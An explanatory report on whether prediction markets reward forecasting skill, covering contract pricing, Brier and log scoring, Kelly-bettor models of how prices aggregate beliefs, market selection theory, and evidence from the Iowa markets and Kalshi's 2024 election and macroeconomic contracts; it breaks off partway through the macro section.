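# Do markets reward good judgment under uncertainty, and how much can be predicted even with complete information?

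## What it means for a market to reward a forecaster

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, a central bank cutting interest rates, or a team winning a title. People trade these contracts until the outcome is known, and the current price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. The University of Iowa has run a small, much-studied prediction market since the 1988 presidential election. The two dominant exchanges today are Kalshi, which operates under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, whose largest exchange is offshore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), trading in the year to February 2026 totaled $39.7 billion on Kalshi (about 87% on sports) and $36.2 billion on Polymarket (about 38% on sports).

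If a price is a forecast, then a person who forecasts better than the price should be able to profit by buying what is too cheap and selling what is too expensive. In this sense, a market might reward good judgment. Checking whether it does requires the arithmetic of a contract, a way to score forecasts, and some care about which question is being asked.

### The contract and its price

The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A "No" contract on the same event pays $1 if it does not happen. Suppose Yes trades at 60 cents, a price that traders commonly read as a 60% chance, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. A buyer who turns out to be right gains 40 cents. A buyer who turns out to be wrong loses the 60 cents. Someone who knows that the true chance is 70% can therefore expect

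0.70 × 40 cents − 0.30 × 60 cents = 28 − 18 = 10 cents

per contract, a return of about 17% on the money staked. In general, if the price is q and the true chance is p, a Yes contract earns p − q on average and a No contract, which costs 1 − q, earns q − p. At p = q neither side has anything to gain.

The p in that formula is the true chance, which the trader never sees. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% when it is actually 55% also expects to make 10 cents, but loses 5 cents on average.

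Reading the price as a probability also requires assuming that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average gain, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) point out in *Prediction Markets*, a survey of the early exchanges. People who could lose their jobs in a recession might pay 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if one occurs, even if the chance is only one in four, because they would need the money more then. The extra 5 cents is in effect an insurance premium. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge this problem but set it aside. For events that don't affect traders' other finances, they thought the sums at stake were small enough to treat traders as risk-neutral. The Iowa market, for example, capped positions at $500. That argument is weaker for the large positions that today's exchanges allow.

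A bookmaker sets its own odds, but prices on Kalshi and Polymarket come from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell against which new orders are matched. In an example from Polymarket's documentation, the highest offer to buy Yes is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40, so the site displays the midpoint, 37, though traders may not be able to trade at that price. A person who correctly puts the chance at 38% disagrees with the displayed price but has no profitable trade at the posted offers, because buying at 40 loses 2 cents on average and selling at 34 loses 4. New contracts are created in pairs. When an order for Yes at 60 cents meets an order for No at 40, the exchange collects the dollar and gives each buyer one side. The winner receives that dollar, so traders as a group can't make a profit, and they lose money after fees.

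The other design is the automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, gave the version that most later theory builds on. If the program has so far sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, its price for Yes is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b is a constant that sets how slowly the price moves. With b = 100 and nothing sold, Yes costs 50 cents. A trader who buys about 40.5 contracts pushes the price to 60 cents and pays $22.31 in all, roughly 55 cents each. Somebody has to fund the program, but the possible loss has a ceiling, here $69.31, however many people trade. The large exchanges have nonetheless gone over to order books. Among the reasons that Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, list are the cost of subsidizing thousands of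 markets at once and regulations drafted with order books in mind.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many events, the score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared differences for Yes and No, which doubles the score, and some put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. This report uses the definition above.

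The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 at best and otherwise negative, so higher is better. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Take two forecasters, Ana and Ben, and three events.

| Event | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Brier, Ana | Brier, Ben | Log, Ana | Log, Ben |
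|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 2 | did not happen | 20% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| 3 | happened | 30% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.16 | −1.20 | −0.51 |
| Average | | | | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Ben has the better Brier score, but their log scores are equal because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.216. So the choice of rule can determine who looks better. The rules differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If Ana had given event 3 a 1% chance, her Brier score on it would have doubled from 0.49 to 0.98, but her log score would have fallen from −1.20 to −4.61. At 0%, her log score would have been minus infinity.

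Another difference between the log and Brier scores appears when there are more than two outcomes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) scores imaginary forecasts of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over the outcomes that did not happen.

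Hanson's market maker pays out in log score. The trader who moved the price from 50 to 60 cents gains $18.23 if the event happens, which is 100 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.5), and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, which is 100 × (ln 0.4 − ln 0.5). *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the general rule, under which each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Unlike an order book, such a market has a built-in link between profit and accuracy. A trader who moves the price to their own forecast has an expected profit equal to their accuracy edge, the amount by which they score better than the price on the same question at the same time.

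People most often cite calibration in favor of a forecaster or a market. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration is worth having, but it is weak evidence of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

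Foster and Hart split the Brier score, where lower is better, into calibration error and what they call refinement, the variation in outcomes among days that got the same forecast. Refinement is low when a forecaster has sorted the days well. A forecaster who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day has sorted them perfectly but is miscalibrated. That forecaster scores 0.0625, far better than the 0.25 scored by a calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

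Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the outcomes are. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomized strategies can do this with no knowledge of what generates the outcomes. A market price can therefore be well calibrated even if it reflects very little knowledge.

### Three questions that come apart

People who argue about prediction markets often mix up three questions: whether the price is accurate, whether accurate people earn more than others, and whether the outcome was predictable. Evidence on one question can be almost useless for answering the other two.

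If a daily contract on a fair coin toss and a daily contract on rain in Foster and Hart's alternating climate are both always priced at 50 cents, both prices are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.25. No forecaster of the coin can beat that score in the long run or earn anything by skill, but anyone who notices the pattern in the rain can make 50 cents a contract every day. Once enough people notice, their trading pushes the rain price close to $1 before wet days and close to 0 before dry ones, so the forecast becomes almost perfect and the profit disappears. The price is then efficient with respect to the pattern, meaning that trading on the pattern earns nothing extra. A complete absence of skilled winners can therefore mean either that the outcome is pure chance or that it is entirely predictable and the price already reflects it.

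Even a forecaster who always knows the exact chance of an event, whom MacKay calls the "savant", cannot be certain of the outcome. On events with a true chance of 70%, the savant's Brier score averages 0.21, while a price of 60 cents averages 0.22. Even a gap this small can be profitable, at least before costs. The trader in the first example had the same 0.01 edge and was making 10 cents on every 60 staked.

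A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still profit, or be more accurate and fail to profit. Suppose that Ben's forecasts in the table were the market's prices, and that Ana bought one contract per event on whichever side she thought was underpriced. She makes 40 cents buying Yes on event 1 at 60 cents and another 40 buying No on event 2 at 60, then loses 40 buying No on event 3 at 40. She ends up 40 cents ahead, even though the prices had a better Brier score than her forecasts. With only three events, that could be luck, but Gu and colleagues give a case where a less accurate forecaster profits on average. The price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%. The forecast is further from the true chance than the price is, but it is on the right side of the price, so the forecaster buys Yes and earns an expected 10 cents per contract.

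Gu and colleagues' example of the reverse has three possible outcomes. The contracts cost 10, 89 and 1 cents, the forecaster gives the outcomes chances of 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster is less so, mainly because the market puts 89% on an outcome with a 10% chance. If the forecaster follows the plausible rule of backing the outcome where the forecast differs most from the price, they buy the first contract, paying 10 cents for something worth 5. Gu and colleagues conclude from such cases that turning accuracy into profit is a separate problem, which depends on how much a forecaster bets and on what. The examples are deliberately extreme and leave out fees and spreads, which would only make it harder for the accurate forecaster to profit.

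### What "complete information" could mean

How much a person could have predicted depends on what they are allowed to know, and "complete information" can mean at least three different things.

For someone trading a contract on whether a company's shares will close higher tomorrow than today, complete information could mean three things. It might mean everything publicly known now, including the accounts, analysts' forecasts and today's prices, all properly weighed. It might mean tomorrow's news but not tomorrow's share prices. The trader would then know what profit the company announced and what the central bank decided, but would still have to guess how other people will react. Or it might mean every fact that bears on the result, including the orders that other traders are about to place.

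The first two sets of information don't help predict a coin toss. The third, which would include the coin's speed and spin at release, might let someone who can do the calculation predict the result. The amount of irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains in the best possible forecast, therefore depends on which information is specified. Calling an outcome "inherently unpredictable" is incomplete without specifying that information.

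Even the first sense leaves out what people know but have never published. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is of this kind. It consists of scattered facts about particular times and places, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, which no one person could collect. Prices let people respond to these facts without knowing them. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users around the world use less, though hardly any of them know what happened. By analogy, a campaign volunteer who sees that the phone banks are empty can sell the candidate's contract, which lowers the price without anyone else learning why. But Hayek was writing about goods, and he claimed only that people "move in the right direction" when a price changes. That is enough for users of tin, but a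 reader who takes 60 cents to mean 60% needs the number itself to be right. Whether it is right depends on how much each trader's knowledge affects the price, which Hayek's essay does not work out.

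## How bets combine into a price and move money between forecasters

The more a trader bets on what they know, the more their knowledge affects the price. The simplest case to work out is a market where everyone uses Kelly betting, which means each trader stakes the share of their wealth that maximizes its expected growth rate, given the probabilities they believe. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) derived the price in such a market and how money moves between traders as the outcomes come in.

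### The price as a weighted average

Suppose a Yes contract costs q and a trader believes the chance is r. The Kelly rule is to stake a fraction (r − q)/(1 − q) of one's wealth on Yes if r is above q, and (q − r)/q on No if r is below q. A trader with wealth w therefore buys

w(r − q) / (q(1 − q))

Yes contracts, where a negative number means that many No contracts. Exchanges create Yes and No contracts in pairs, so the price has to settle where these numbers sum to zero over all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone, which leaves the condition that w(r − q) sums to zero. If w stands for each trader's share of all the money, the shares sum to 1 and

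q = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth. The derivation ignores fees and assumes no trader is big enough to worry about moving the price.

In a market with two traders, A has $75 and believes the chance is 60%, while B has $25 and believes it is 20%. The price is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 cents. At that price, A stakes $15, or 20% of their wealth, and gets 30 Yes contracts. B also stakes $15, or 60% of their wealth, and gets 30 No contracts. At 55 cents, B would want about 35 No contracts and A only about 15 Yes contracts, so the price would fall.

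The winner collects the loser's $15. If the two then bet on another event of the same kind, and again put its probability at 60% and 20%, the price is no longer 50 cents.

| | First bet | After the event happens | After it fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wealth | $75 | $90 | $60 |
| B's wealth | $25 | $10 | $40 |
| Price | 50 cents | 56 cents | 44 cents |

Although neither trader has learned anything, the price rises after the event happens because the trader who thought it more likely now has more of the money.

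The transfer follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose an observer is initially 75% sure that A's forecasts are right and 25% sure that B's are. The observer's own probability for the event is then 50%, the same as the price. If the event happens, the observer multiplies 75% by the 60% that A gave it and divides by 50%. The result is 90%, which is also A's new share of the money. Any bet multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by r/q if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, and Bayes' rule changes the observer's confidence in that bettor by the same factors. Starting wealth corresponds to the observer's initial confidence, but it may be a poor measure of forecasting skill, since people can be rich for unrelated reasons.

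Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, who started with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs and bet repeatedly on an event with a true chance of 50%. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders at that point were those who believed the chance was about two thirds.

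### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

The same arithmetic limits how much worse than its best trader a Kelly market can do. Log loss is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Let L be the market price's total log loss over a series of events and Lᵢ the total for one trader. Each bet multiplies the trader's wealth by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the price gave to it. Over the whole series these factors multiply to e^(L − Lᵢ), so a trader who starts with a share w of the money ends with w × e^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms,

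L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/w).

If the best forecaster starts with 1% of the money, the price's total log loss exceeds theirs by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 1,000 events, that averages less than 0.005 per event. The limit holds however the outcomes are produced, even if an adversary picks them.

The formula also implies that the logarithm of the factor by which a Kelly bettor's wealth grows equals the bettor's total log score minus the price's. Gu and colleagues' example of a more accurate forecaster who loses money is consistent with this, because the forecaster gives 0% to the most likely outcome and so has a log score of minus infinity whenever it occurs.

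The guarantee is weaker for someone who starts with very little. When the true chance is 70% and the price is 60 cents, a trader who knows the true chance gains an average of about 0.022 in log score per event over the market price. If that trader started with a millionth of the market's money, they would need about 640 such events to multiply their money by a million, even if the price stayed at 60 cents throughout.

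### When traders bet more or less than Kelly

Many practitioners stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, either because full Kelly makes their wealth swing too much or because they don't fully trust their own estimates. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that both motives can justify the same bet. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is identical to betting full Kelly on the belief λr + (1 − λ)q, a weighted average of the bettor's estimate r and the price q. If A believes 60% and uses half Kelly at a price of 50 cents, A bets like a full Kelly bettor who believes 55%.

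Moving one's own estimate toward the market price is often sensible. In one online sports-forecasting contest, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

When traders bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, each trader's weight in the price is their wealth times λ instead of their wealth alone. If A moves to half Kelly and B doesn't, the price in the example drops from 50 to 44 cents, although neither has changed their beliefs. If everyone uses the same fraction, the opening price stays the same but money moves between traders more slowly. In a simulation with 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was still swinging after 150 rounds. It behaved like a running average in which each past result counts about 4% less with every new round, so recent results had too much influence.

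Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered bolder traders, who are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets, and concluded that the price need not equal their average belief. Each trader puts the whole budget on Yes if their belief is above the price and on No if it is below, however small the difference. At a price of q dollars, Yes buyers pay q of the dollar behind each pair of contracts, so they must hold a share q of the money. The price therefore settles where it equals the share of money held by traders whose beliefs are above it. At 33 cents, traders who think the chance is above 33% hold 33% of the money, regardless of how far above 33% their estimates are.

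With traders of this kind, the price in the A and B example would be 60 cents, because A has three quarters of the money and keeps buying until the price reaches A's belief. The price would be the same whether B believed 20% or 50%.

Manski showed that if such a price is q, the average belief can lie anywhere between q² and 2q − q². A price of 50 cents is consistent with an average belief of anything from 25% to 75%, and a price of 90 cents with anything from 81% to 99%. Traders who partly adjust their beliefs toward the price stay on the same side of it and place the same bets, so their adjustment doesn't make the price more informative.

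Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had chosen the worst case. They first assumed that traders value wealth by its logarithm and so make Kelly bets. The price then equals the average belief, provided wealth is unrelated to belief. They next varied the traders' attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief, though risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps. Doubling the spread increased the gaps, but they stayed small for ordinary levels of caution. Very cautious traders pushed prices toward $0 or $1 because they bet much only when the price was far from their own belief, which gave extreme opinions more influence.

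Their evidence on actual beliefs is thinner. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Under a range of assumptions about risk and how beliefs were distributed, these two numbers imply an average belief of between 54% and 59% that Bush would win. They also compared prices for American football games with the probabilities stated by contest players, an average of 1,320 per game. The price was generally close to the players' average, and where it differed it was further from 50 cents. But the contest players weren't necessarily the traders.

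The reply is weaker on a third data set. Respondents to the Michigan Survey of Consumers put the chance that a stock fund would gain at least 10% in a year at 31% on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With opinions this varied, the price that Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated depended heavily on the traders' attitudes to risk. Manski accepted the result for traders with logarithmic utility, so the two sides agree on the theory but disagree about which kinds of traders to expect.

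*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questioned whether the dispute matters. The post argued that supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict well, which doesn't require prices to be average beliefs, and that Manski had not offered a better way to combine what people know. In the A and B example, for instance, the price that ignores B is the better forecast if the true chance is 60%. Only comparing prices with outcomes can show how accurate the prices are.

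How people bet matters more for what happens to their money. Someone who bets everything on one side loses it all the first time they are wrong, so a single unlikely result can wipe out the best forecaster in a market of all-or-nothing bettors.

### The claim that accurate traders take over

The idea that markets move money to the people who judge best is older than the Kelly model, and economists call it the market selection hypothesis. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces it to arguments about firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that act as if they are maximizing profit will grow while others shrink, so economists can assume profit maximization even if no manager calculates it. Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that success depends on beating actual competitors, so "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors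 loaf." In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasters, arguing that if one group consistently predicted share prices better than others, it would grow richer, its forecasts would carry more weight, and the price would move closer to the true value.

Cootner's argument holds in a Kelly market with a fixed set of traders, but with Alchian's qualification. Suppose the true chance is 50%, one trader with three quarters of the money always believes it is 45%, and another with the remaining quarter always believes it is 65%. The opening price is 50 cents because their errors cancel. Over many rounds the first trader, who is less wrong, takes nearly all the money. The price settles at 45 cents, which is less accurate than the opening price, because the second trader no longer has enough money to offset the first trader's error.

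It is harder to establish whether selection works when people also spend some of their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in a complete market, where people can bet on every distinction between possible outcomes, a trader's survival depends only on their beliefs and patience. Their proof assumes that traders live forever and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If all traders are equally patient and one knows the true chances, those who never come to agree with that trader eventually lose their whole share of the resources. Among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and consider the truth possible, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster and drive out the rest.

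Attitudes to risk make no difference under these conditions. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that they do matter if the economy's resources keep growing. They also matter for people who reinvest a fixed pot of money, because a Kelly bettor may take the money of a better forecaster who sizes bets in some other way, as Beygelzimer and colleagues point out.

### How accurate traders can still lose out

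Patience can outweigh accuracy. The 2008 chapter by Blume and Easley gives each trader a survival index,

ln β − D,

where β measures patience and D is the average amount by which the trader's log score falls short of the score of someone who knows the true chances. For a trader who values wealth by its logarithm, β is also the share of wealth they keep invested each round. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share. Suppose the true chance is 70%. One trader knows this but spends 4% of their wealth each round, while another believes 60% and spends 1%. The first has an index of −0.041 and the second −0.032, so the trader who is wrong ends up with everything and the price settles at 60 cents. A professional who lives off their winnings is in the first trader's position.

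If several traders tie for the highest index, the price may never settle. Suppose the true chance is 50%, and two equally patient traders believe it is 40% and 60%. They are equally wrong, so their relative wealth follows a random walk with no trend. Each will repeatedly gain almost all the money and then lose it, and the price will keep wandering between 40 and 60 cents.

Accurate traders can also lose wealth to less accurate ones when the bet they need doesn't exist. In an example from the same chapter, two people save by buying the only asset on sale. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and no contract lets the accurate saver bet against the optimist's forecast. By date 10 the accurate saver holds only about 2.5% of their combined wealth, and that share keeps falling. In a related example,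 Blume and Easley find that when the missing bets are added, the optimist's share shrinks toward zero instead. A prediction market offers such bets, but only on the questions it lists.

A continual supply of new traders is another obstacle. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that noise traders, who trade for reasons other than information, could prosper as a group even though each would probably fail, because a few would get lucky and become very rich. Blume and Easley reply that this cannot last with a fixed number of traders, because every noise trader's share of wealth shrinks to nothing in the long run.

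Real traders die or quit, and others replace them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market where newcomers ignore the past record and start from naive forecasts, so disagreement never ends. The largest fortunes go to people who made bold bets and were lucky. Because the price weights beliefs by wealth, these people's opinions pull it away from the true probability. Unusually, the true probability in this model is the unweighted average of everyone's beliefs, as it might be for a wave of business confidence. The result therefore applies better to financial markets than to contracts on hurricanes.

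Traders who learn well can still lose everything to traders who learn slightly better. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies learning methods that guarantee a limit on regret, the amount by which a trader's total log score falls short of that of the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. Under a good method, total regret grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. But the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth depends on the difference in their total regret, so a trader survives only if their total regret stays within some constant of every rival's.

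Suppose one trader's regret after T rounds is ln T, while a rival's stops growing. The rival can achieve this by using Bayes' rule on a short list of candidate probabilities that includes the true one. After 1,000 rounds, the first trader's regret averages only 0.007 per round, but their wealth relative to the rival's has fallen to roughly a thousandth of its starting value. After a million rounds, it has fallen to roughly a millionth.

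If the list leaves out the true probability, even by a tiny margin, the result reverses and the Bayesian's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero, though this can take a very long time. Someone certain that a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time loses about 0.0002 in log score per toss compared with the truth, so their total loss would take about 55,000 tosses to exceed a regret of ln T.

*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) models a market in which all traders see a public signal that carries some information about economic growth. In this model, a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise can outlast one who trusts it too much.

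These results all concern the long run, and prediction markets may not last long enough for selection to have much effect. The Iowa market mainly covers US presidential elections, which happen every four years, and its $500 limit on positions keeps successful traders from gaining much influence over the price. Blume and Easley (2006) raise the possibility in *The Market Organism* that the Iowa prices are accurate at least as much because traders learn from the price as because money moves toward better forecasters.

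## Checking how accurate the price is

A single outcome is almost no evidence about whether a price was right. If a contract priced at 30 cents pays out, the event may still have had a 30% chance. Researchers usually test calibration by grouping many contracts by price and checking whether the share that paid out matches the price. Since a price can be calibrated without reflecting much knowledge, they also score it against rival forecasts of the same events. Both forecasts must date from the same moment for a fair comparison, since a later one can draw on more news. Researchers can also calculate whether trading on the rival forecast would have made money.

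### The Iowa market and its marginal traders

For the 1988 presidential election, the Iowa market was open only to members of the university. Its shares paid $2.50 times a candidate's share of the popular vote, so a price of $1.33 for George Bush was a forecast of 53.2%. According to Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, 192 people invested a total of $4,967. On the eve of the election, their prices implied that Bush would lead Michael Dukakis by 8.1% of the two-party vote. The actual lead was 7.9%, and the final polls of six organizations ranged from 4.2% to 11.6%. Those polls were at least a day older than the eve-of-election price, but the market's average price over the days of each poll was also closer to the result than the poll was.

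The traders were partisan. After the third debate, 80% of the traders who supported Dukakis thought his side had done better, compared with 22% of those who supported Bush. On balance, each group bought shares in its own candidate.

Forsythe and colleagues proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis to explain how such people produced an accurate price. The hypothesis is that most traders may be biased, but the price depends on a smaller group who keep making offers close to it, buying from people who undervalue a candidate and selling to people who overvalue one. To identify this group, the researchers looked for traders who, on at least three days in the last three weeks, had an offer that was within two cents of the day's last price or that someone else accepted. The 22 traders who qualified had invested an average of $56, compared with $21 for the others, and their trades showed no bias toward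 the candidate they preferred. Their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for the other 170 traders.

The returns are weaker support for the hypothesis than they look. People who post offers and wait for others to accept them earn the gap between buying and selling prices, which takes no special insight into elections. The largest profit was also only $13.54. Luck is a less likely explanation for the accuracy of the price, because the same team ran seven more election markets in 1990 and 1991, and all but one forecast well. The exception was a market on the Illinois Senate race, which hardly anyone at Iowa wanted to trade.

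### Kalshi in the 2024 election

The 2024 presidential election allowed a test on a far larger scale. Through the autumn, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a better chance of winning than the leading poll-based models did. These are statistical programs that turn polls into probabilities. Critics said that the traders were mostly young men and that the price reflected their politics. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) examined that claim using anonymized trading records that Kalshi supplied. The records cover $338 million of purchases between October 4, when Kalshi first listed election contracts, and election day.

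The critics were right about who was trading, since about 86% of the traders were men and just over half were under 30. But the money came mostly from Democratic areas. Weighted by trading volume, the traders' home zip codes had voted 28% Republican.

Crane and Strumpf computed a Brier score for each forecaster on each day from October 7 to November 5 and averaged the results. In the national race, Polymarket scored 0.166, the British betting exchange Betfair 0.176, a consensus of UK bookmakers 0.179 and Kalshi 0.185. The poll-based models did worse, with 0.241 for Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin and 0.252 for both FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*. PredictIt, a US exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

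The thirty days of scores provide little evidence because they all depend on the same outcome. A forecaster who says 60% every day scores 0.16 if Trump wins and 0.36 if he loses, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The markets averaged 57% to 60% for Trump and the models 50% to 51%, so the markets ranked higher mostly because Trump won. If he had lost, the models would have ranked higher. By Bayes' rule, someone who was equally confident in a 60% forecast and a 50% forecast before the election should be only about 55% confident in the 60% forecast after seeing Trump win.

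Scoring more contests gives a better test of accuracy, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if the contests were independent, because polls that miss in one state tend to miss in the same direction in others. Trump won all seven battleground states, where Kalshi scored 0.182, *The Economist* 0.213 and FiveThirtyEight 0.230. The table compares Kalshi with FiveThirtyEight over wider groups of contests and shows how much people spent on the Kalshi contracts. The last column gives the return, before fees, to someone who bought one Kalshi contract a day in each contest, on whichever side FiveThirtyEight's model gave a higher probability than the price implied.

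| Contests | Spent on Kalshi | Brier, Kalshi | Brier, FiveThirtyEight | Return from trading on FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | −92% |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | −8% |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | +5% |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | +58% |

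The 92% loss in the national race was close to one losing bet repeated for a month. A trader who followed *The Economist* lost the entire stake, because its forecast gave Harris a higher chance than the market price did every day. In the Senate races, where the winners were more mixed, the market's advantage almost disappeared.

In the House races, the model was clearly more accurate than Kalshi, which had the better score in only four of the 24 districts. Kalshi had opened those contracts just six days before the election. The result fits the idea that a market needs money in it to be accurate, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to tell whether Kalshi did worse because of light trading or by chance.

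The four uncapped markets also can't be counted as four separate successes, because their traders could see one another's prices, and Kalshi's price followed Polymarket's closely. Polymarket's price for Trump was on average 2.4 percentage points higher, which gave it the best score. During those weeks, a single trader on Polymarket was building a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the difference that trader caused.

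### Who set the price on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf also sorted the traders by how often they traded, and found that returns after fees rose with activity.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return on dollars traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

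People who traded more than once had better returns than those who traded once, but this doesn't show that trading more makes people better at it. People who lose their first bet may stop, while winners have more money to keep trading. About half of each group's lead over the one-trade group comes from which side people took, since those who traded once put 73% of their money in the main presidential contracts on Harris, who lost. Frequent traders also buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly. Return is profit divided by volume, so the extra volume pulls their return toward zero.

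Comparing the prices paid with the results avoids some of these problems. On the two main presidential contracts, users who made only one trade paid an average of 43.8 cents and won 27.5% of the time. The most active group paid 51.8 cents and won 50.8% of the time, so they paid almost exactly a fair price. With each purchase weighted equally, this group showed no special ability to pick the winner. Most of its volume came from traders who held both sides of a contract, so the outcome had little effect on their profits.

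Crane and Strumpf compared traders from Republican and Democratic areas to see whether politics affected the price. Among people who traded once, those from Republican areas put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates. Among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, the difference was zero. Crane and Strumpf call this the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market.

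This is good evidence that the traders' politics did not distort the price much, but weaker evidence that the active traders were the ones who knew what was going to happen, since they could have been keeping Kalshi in line with prices elsewhere. Active traders who stuck mainly to one side still showed a political gap of 4.8 percentage points, so much of the narrowing comes from people no longer favoring one side as they trade more.

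Evidence from earlier elections makes the assessment less dependent on 2024. Rhode and Strumpf found that New York's betting markets favored the eventual winner in all but one of the presidential elections from 1884 to 1940, most of them before scientific polling existed. In a 2026 study of returns since 1880, Zitzewitz found no evidence that markets had overpriced candidates of the left or the right.

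### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Economic statistics give more outcomes to check prices against than elections do, because new figures come out every month. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tested Kalshi's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate since 2022. Kalshi lists several contracts on each number, each with a different threshold. In July 2025, for example, a contract on the Fed's rate being above 4% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and one on its being above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the rate would be above 4% but no higher than 4.25%. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives a probability for each range, from which Diercks and colleagues calculated the mean, the median and the most likely value.

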